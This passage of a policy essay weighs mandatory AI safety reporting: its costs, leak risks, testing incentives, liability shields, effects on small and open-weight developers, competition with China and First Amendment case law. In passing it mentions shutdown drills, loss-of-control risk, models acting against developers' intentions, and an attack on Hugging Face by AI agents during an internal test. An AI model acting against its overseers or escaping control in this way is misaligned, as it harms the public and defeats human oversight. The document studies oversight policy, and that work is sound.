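The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that reporting would take each company about 333 hours a year, which would cost roughly $67,000 at $200 an hour. That estimate covers little more than answering the questions. To produce filings like the imagined company's, a developer would also have to run forecasting studies, hacking tests timed against human experts, and shutdown drills.

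Suppose all this costs $5 million a year for each of 15 companies, or $75 million in total. If the reports could prevent a $1 billion disaster, the figure in several of the laws, they would have to cut its yearly chance by 7.5 percentage points to pay for themselves, which is hard to believe. For a $100 billion disaster, such as a serious epidemic, they would only have to cut the chance by 0.075 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.925%. The fourth claim therefore depends on taking very large disasters seriously, and someone who thinks they are practically impossible will reasonably consider the reports a waste of money.

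The cost estimates also leave out what officials might do after reading a report. If they hold back a model that earns $55 million a day, a week's delay costs $385 million, about five times as much as a year of reporting by the whole industry. Supporters can fairly reply that this is a cost of the decision to stop the model, which officials would have to justify separately. Opponents suspect that reporting leads to such decisions, and some of them probably object more to that prospect than to the reporting itself.

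### Would the filings help spies?

A government collection of reports from every frontier developer would be an attractive target for hackers. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A foreign intelligence service could use the capability predictions to decide which company's weights were most worth stealing. Criminals could study the descriptions of safeguards for weaknesses, and a saboteur could use the shutdown plans to take a model offline.

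Kolt and colleagues would reduce the danger by giving each recipient only the information it needs. Details of training methods, data and computing power would go only to government. Other developers and independent experts would see the information about risks and safeguards, sometimes with the developer's name removed. With so few frontier developers, the name would often be easy to guess. Within government, the most dangerous findings might go to only a few offices. If each office that holds a filing has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with ten offices and 4% with two.

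Such secrecy may keep a warning from the people who can act on it. A hospital's computer staff won't know to replace an old system if the reason to do so is in a classified report they can't see. Officials could pass on the warning without the evidence, but some hospitals would ignore it.

Companies can also leave the secrets most useful to an attacker out of the filing. For example, an official needs to know that two people can stop every copy of a model within 30 minutes and that the last drill worked, but not which commands they use. Officials could read any remaining sensitive details on the company's premises. Spies can already attack the company, which holds all this information and the model weights, so a careful filing adds fairly little risk, although copying everything into a government database could add a lot.

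### Tests that companies would stop running

Kolt and colleagues warn that requiring developers to disclose safety test results may deter some of them from testing rigorously. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a capability that the company must report. The company expects reporting it to cost another $50 million in delays and bad publicity. On average, the company would then save $6 million by skipping the test.

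A law can require developers to test their models, but a company that doesn't want to find anything can still run the tests badly. To prevent this, officials would have to specify the method in detail and keep updating it, or send their own testers. A duty to report works much better with one of these measures than alone.

Predictions create a similar problem in court. Suppose the imagined company reports a 20% chance that its next model will be able to break into company networks without help. It releases the model anyway, criminals use it to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The family's lawyer would show the jury the filing as proof that the company foresaw the danger. The company's lawyers can expect this, and will probably advise it to file a lower number or a vaguer prediction.

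Kolt and colleagues recommend protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in reporting, as some environmental and financial laws do. American securities law is a close precedent. Since 1995 it has protected companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided the companies label the forecasts as such and include meaningful warnings. Moran's incident-reporting bill would keep developers' reports out of lawsuits altogether. OpenAI, however, says in its blueprint that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors from responsibility".

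A law could bar the use of a company's filing as evidence in court while leaving the company liable for the harm it causes. People harmed could still sue and demand the internal emails in which engineers discussed the danger. The protection should cover only honest filings, and only the filing itself. Otherwise a company could keep embarrassing documents from a jury by attaching them to its report.

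### Small companies and open-weight developers

A $5 million reporting cost is 0.025% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but 5% for one with $100 million. Large companies could welcome the rules because the cost would hurt smaller competitors more.

The usual solution is to exempt small companies. Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would exclude start-ups based on revenue or research spending. In its blueprint, OpenAI also wants to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups. These exemptions mostly address the complaint about entrenchment, though a revenue test could miss a company like Safe Superintelligence. A short form would be better than a full exemption. A small developer above the compute threshold could report its training dates, planned compute and emergency contacts, and complete the rest only if officials asked. Kolt and colleagues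 add that a well-funded agency could help developers prepare their disclosures.

Open-weight developers object that, in an honest filing, they must admit that nobody can recall their model or keep its safeguards in place. This looks alarming next to a closed developer's filing, even if the open model is weaker. They may also fear that officials will collect such admissions for a year and then propose a ban. Anderljung and colleagues call open-sourcing an important public good, but think developers should perhaps hold back potentially dangerous models until they can release them safely.

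These developers have taken different positions. In July 2025 Meta, then the leading American publisher of open-weight models, refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Mistral, a French company that also publishes weights, signed it.

### What the public would not see

If every report is confidential, the public can't tell whether officials have ignored one. According to Roll Call, Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said at an event in September that the bill would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". She said the alternative was to bury it in the national security apparatus.

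CSET wants companies to explain publicly how they assess and manage risks, with enough evidence, including forecasting exercises, for outside experts to form their own opinions. It accepts that a government may have reason to keep some frontier capabilities secret for a while so that officials can prepare. But it argues that people outside government can respond only to what they know, and that too much secrecy could make other countries suspicious.

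One compromise is to delay publication. Officials could announce immediately that a company had filed, then publish each prediction after its deadline had passed, along with what happened. Readers would learn which companies make honest forecasts, and by then the prediction would be less useful to a spy. But a hospital that needed the warning in advance would get it too late, so officials would still have to issue public alerts about the most urgent dangers.

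### Competition with China

Johnson objected to a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China". Requiring a report is a much smaller step, and a few hundred hours of paperwork won't determine which country leads in AI.

A more careful version of the objection is that the rules would bind only American companies, and that officials would use the reports to delay those companies' models one by one. If the United States had a six-month lead, a two-week delay would use up about 8% of it. This is a fair argument against letting officials block models for weak reasons, but a poor one against requiring developers to tell them that a model exists.

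Some reports could protect the lead. CSET warns that the Chinese Communist Party could steal America's most advanced models and quickly adapt them to its own purposes. A theft would end a six-month lead immediately, so telling an agency who holds the weights and how well they are guarded could matter more than the two weeks. OpenAI's blueprint argues that competition could intensify if developers and democratic governments lack shared measurements of how far AI has automated its own development. A country that doesn't know how close its rival is may assume the worst. But an official announcement that an American company expects a powerful cyberweapon next year could easily make China hurry.

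### Compelled speech

American courts treat an order to publish information as a regulation of speech, so a company can ask a judge to block it under the First Amendment. The government's chances depend on how the judge classifies the information. The table combines the standards in Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, with one from CDT (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group:

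| Standard | What it usually covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Orders to say something specific | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; the government rarely wins |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, with no more disclosure than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to the government's interest and no undue burden; the government usually wins |
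| Rational-basis review | Disclosures about conduct the government regulates | A rational connection to a legitimate interest unrelated to speech |

*Zauderer* was a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so. Lower courts later applied the case's lenient test to many other factual disclosures, including health warnings and labels showing where meat came from.

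In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the *Zauderer* test. California had required anti-abortion pregnancy centres to post notices about state services, including abortion. The court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, judges have since applied this reasoning well outside politics. Some have blocked cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk.

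*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI reporting. California required social media companies to send the state reports on their content rules, including how those rules defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. FIRE (2024), a free-speech group, told the court that content rules are not commercial speech and that the law gave the state a way to pressure platforms. A lower court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. The Ninth Circuit suggested that a law could still require companies to disclose the policies they already have.

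### The rulings of November 2026

In the most relevant ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (November 9, 2026), the Ninth Circuit considered two California climate disclosure laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because these were facts that investors could use.

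But the court held that California probably could not make companies publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. Such a report requires a company to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to judge how it should respond. The court called these subjective judgments on a politically contested subject and applied strict scrutiny. It thought the state could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead.

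The decision was 2–1 and preliminary. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), Judge Mark Bennett, who also sat on the *X Corp.* panel, would have blocked even the emissions figures because he did not think usefulness to investors alone made them commercial speech. The full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could still change the result. Justice Clarence Thomas has already written that the Court should reconsider *Zauderer*, as AEI, a conservative think tank, notes.

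A California law that requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data is now before the same court, after Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, applying intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer*, but he warned that xAI might still win later. The Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief supporting the state. One of its lawyers said in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that the companies building these systems should not also decide "what the public gets to know about them".

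At a hearing on November 18, the appeals judges seemed sceptical of xAI's challenge to California's AI training data disclosure law and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on climate change and drug prices (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). xAI also argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). A confidential filing to government would weaken that argument, because competitors would not see the secrets.

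### Would a confidential prediction be different?

These were all state laws, and most were meant to inform the public. A confidential filing with a federal security agency has a better chance in court. Governments routinely collect private information to regulate conduct, from tax returns to drug trial results, and a judge might put AI filings in the same category. The company also would not have to give its customers a message it disagrees with.

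Even under strict scrutiny, the government could argue that preventing a mass-casualty attack is a compelling interest and that a confidential report is a narrower means than a public one. It could add that officials can't estimate a secret model's abilities themselves, and that voluntary disclosure has sometimes come months late. These arguments are stronger than the ones California gave when the judges in the climate case asked about alternatives.

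A disclosure law could face a First Amendment challenge even if the reports stay confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online companies write reports on the risks their products posed to children. The court applied strict scrutiny, even though the reports were confidential, because companies had to give opinions about harmful content. The government would have to persuade a judge that a forecast of a model's hacking ability is different. It has a reasonable argument, because whether a model can break into a test network has nothing to do with what anyone may read or publish.

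The 2024 proposal's three disclosures would probably fare differently:

- The shutdown plan is the safest. The number of running copies and the time taken to stop them in the last drill are facts about the company's own operations, much like its emissions.
- A capability prediction is less secure because it is a judgment about the future. But a 20% chance that a model will pass a named test by a fixed date is much narrower than an essay on how climate change might affect a business. A company could still argue that the subject is controversial, and could cite the president, who has called the warnings about AI a "hoax".
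- A statement that the remaining risk is acceptable is the most exposed, since it asks for a value judgment. Congress would do better to ask which safeguards the company uses and how it reached its decision.

Sokhansanj and Arnold both advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to connect those facts to the product. Legislators could require copies of any forecast a company has already made, since the existence of that forecast is a fact. But a company could then avoid the duty by not making forecasts. Congress may have a stronger legal position if it requires companies to run particular tests, which regulates what they do, and then to report the scores.

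### Who supports what

President Trump opposes new restrictions from Congress. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. But officials can't make much use of that power if they don't know that anything is wrong. His administration seems to accept this, since it set up voluntary reviews of new models and signed an accord with the companies. It objects more to making disclosure compulsory than to disclosure itself.

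Many congressional proposals would make some of this compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to run a programme to test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was doing some of this informally but wanted to "put a little more process around it". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, thinks the industry should first write its own rules, some of which Congress could then turn into law.

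Among developers, xAI has opposed disclosure most actively in court. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports that it sued Colorado in April 2026 over the state's AI law. Yet in 2025 xAI agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code, which asks developers to forecast when their models will reach higher levels of risk, so its objection seems to depend on what it has to disclose and to whom.

Anthropic's 2025 framework is modest. A company would publish its safety policy and, when it released a model, a summary of its tests. It could redact trade secrets if it briefly explained why, and it would have 30 days to correct a violation. Intentionally false statements would be illegal. The framework defined catastrophic risk as harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats or from models acting against their developers' intentions. That definition excludes a criminal's use of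 an obedient model to attack a power grid. Anthropic's October 2026 draft bill goes much further, covering hacking and providing for court-ordered suspensions.

OpenAI's blueprint proposes more than the 2025 framework did. It includes yearly audits, whistleblower protection and compulsory testing by CAISI. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Developers would also share measurements of how much AI is speeding up their own research, which would give officials some of the warning they lacked in the 2024 loss-of-control story. In return, federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

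The blueprint's reporting duty covers incidents "involving deployed models". Read literally, this would have excluded the attack on Hugging Face less than six weeks later, because the agents responsible were taking part in an internal test. Neither company's document asks developers for a dated capability prediction or a shutdown plan.
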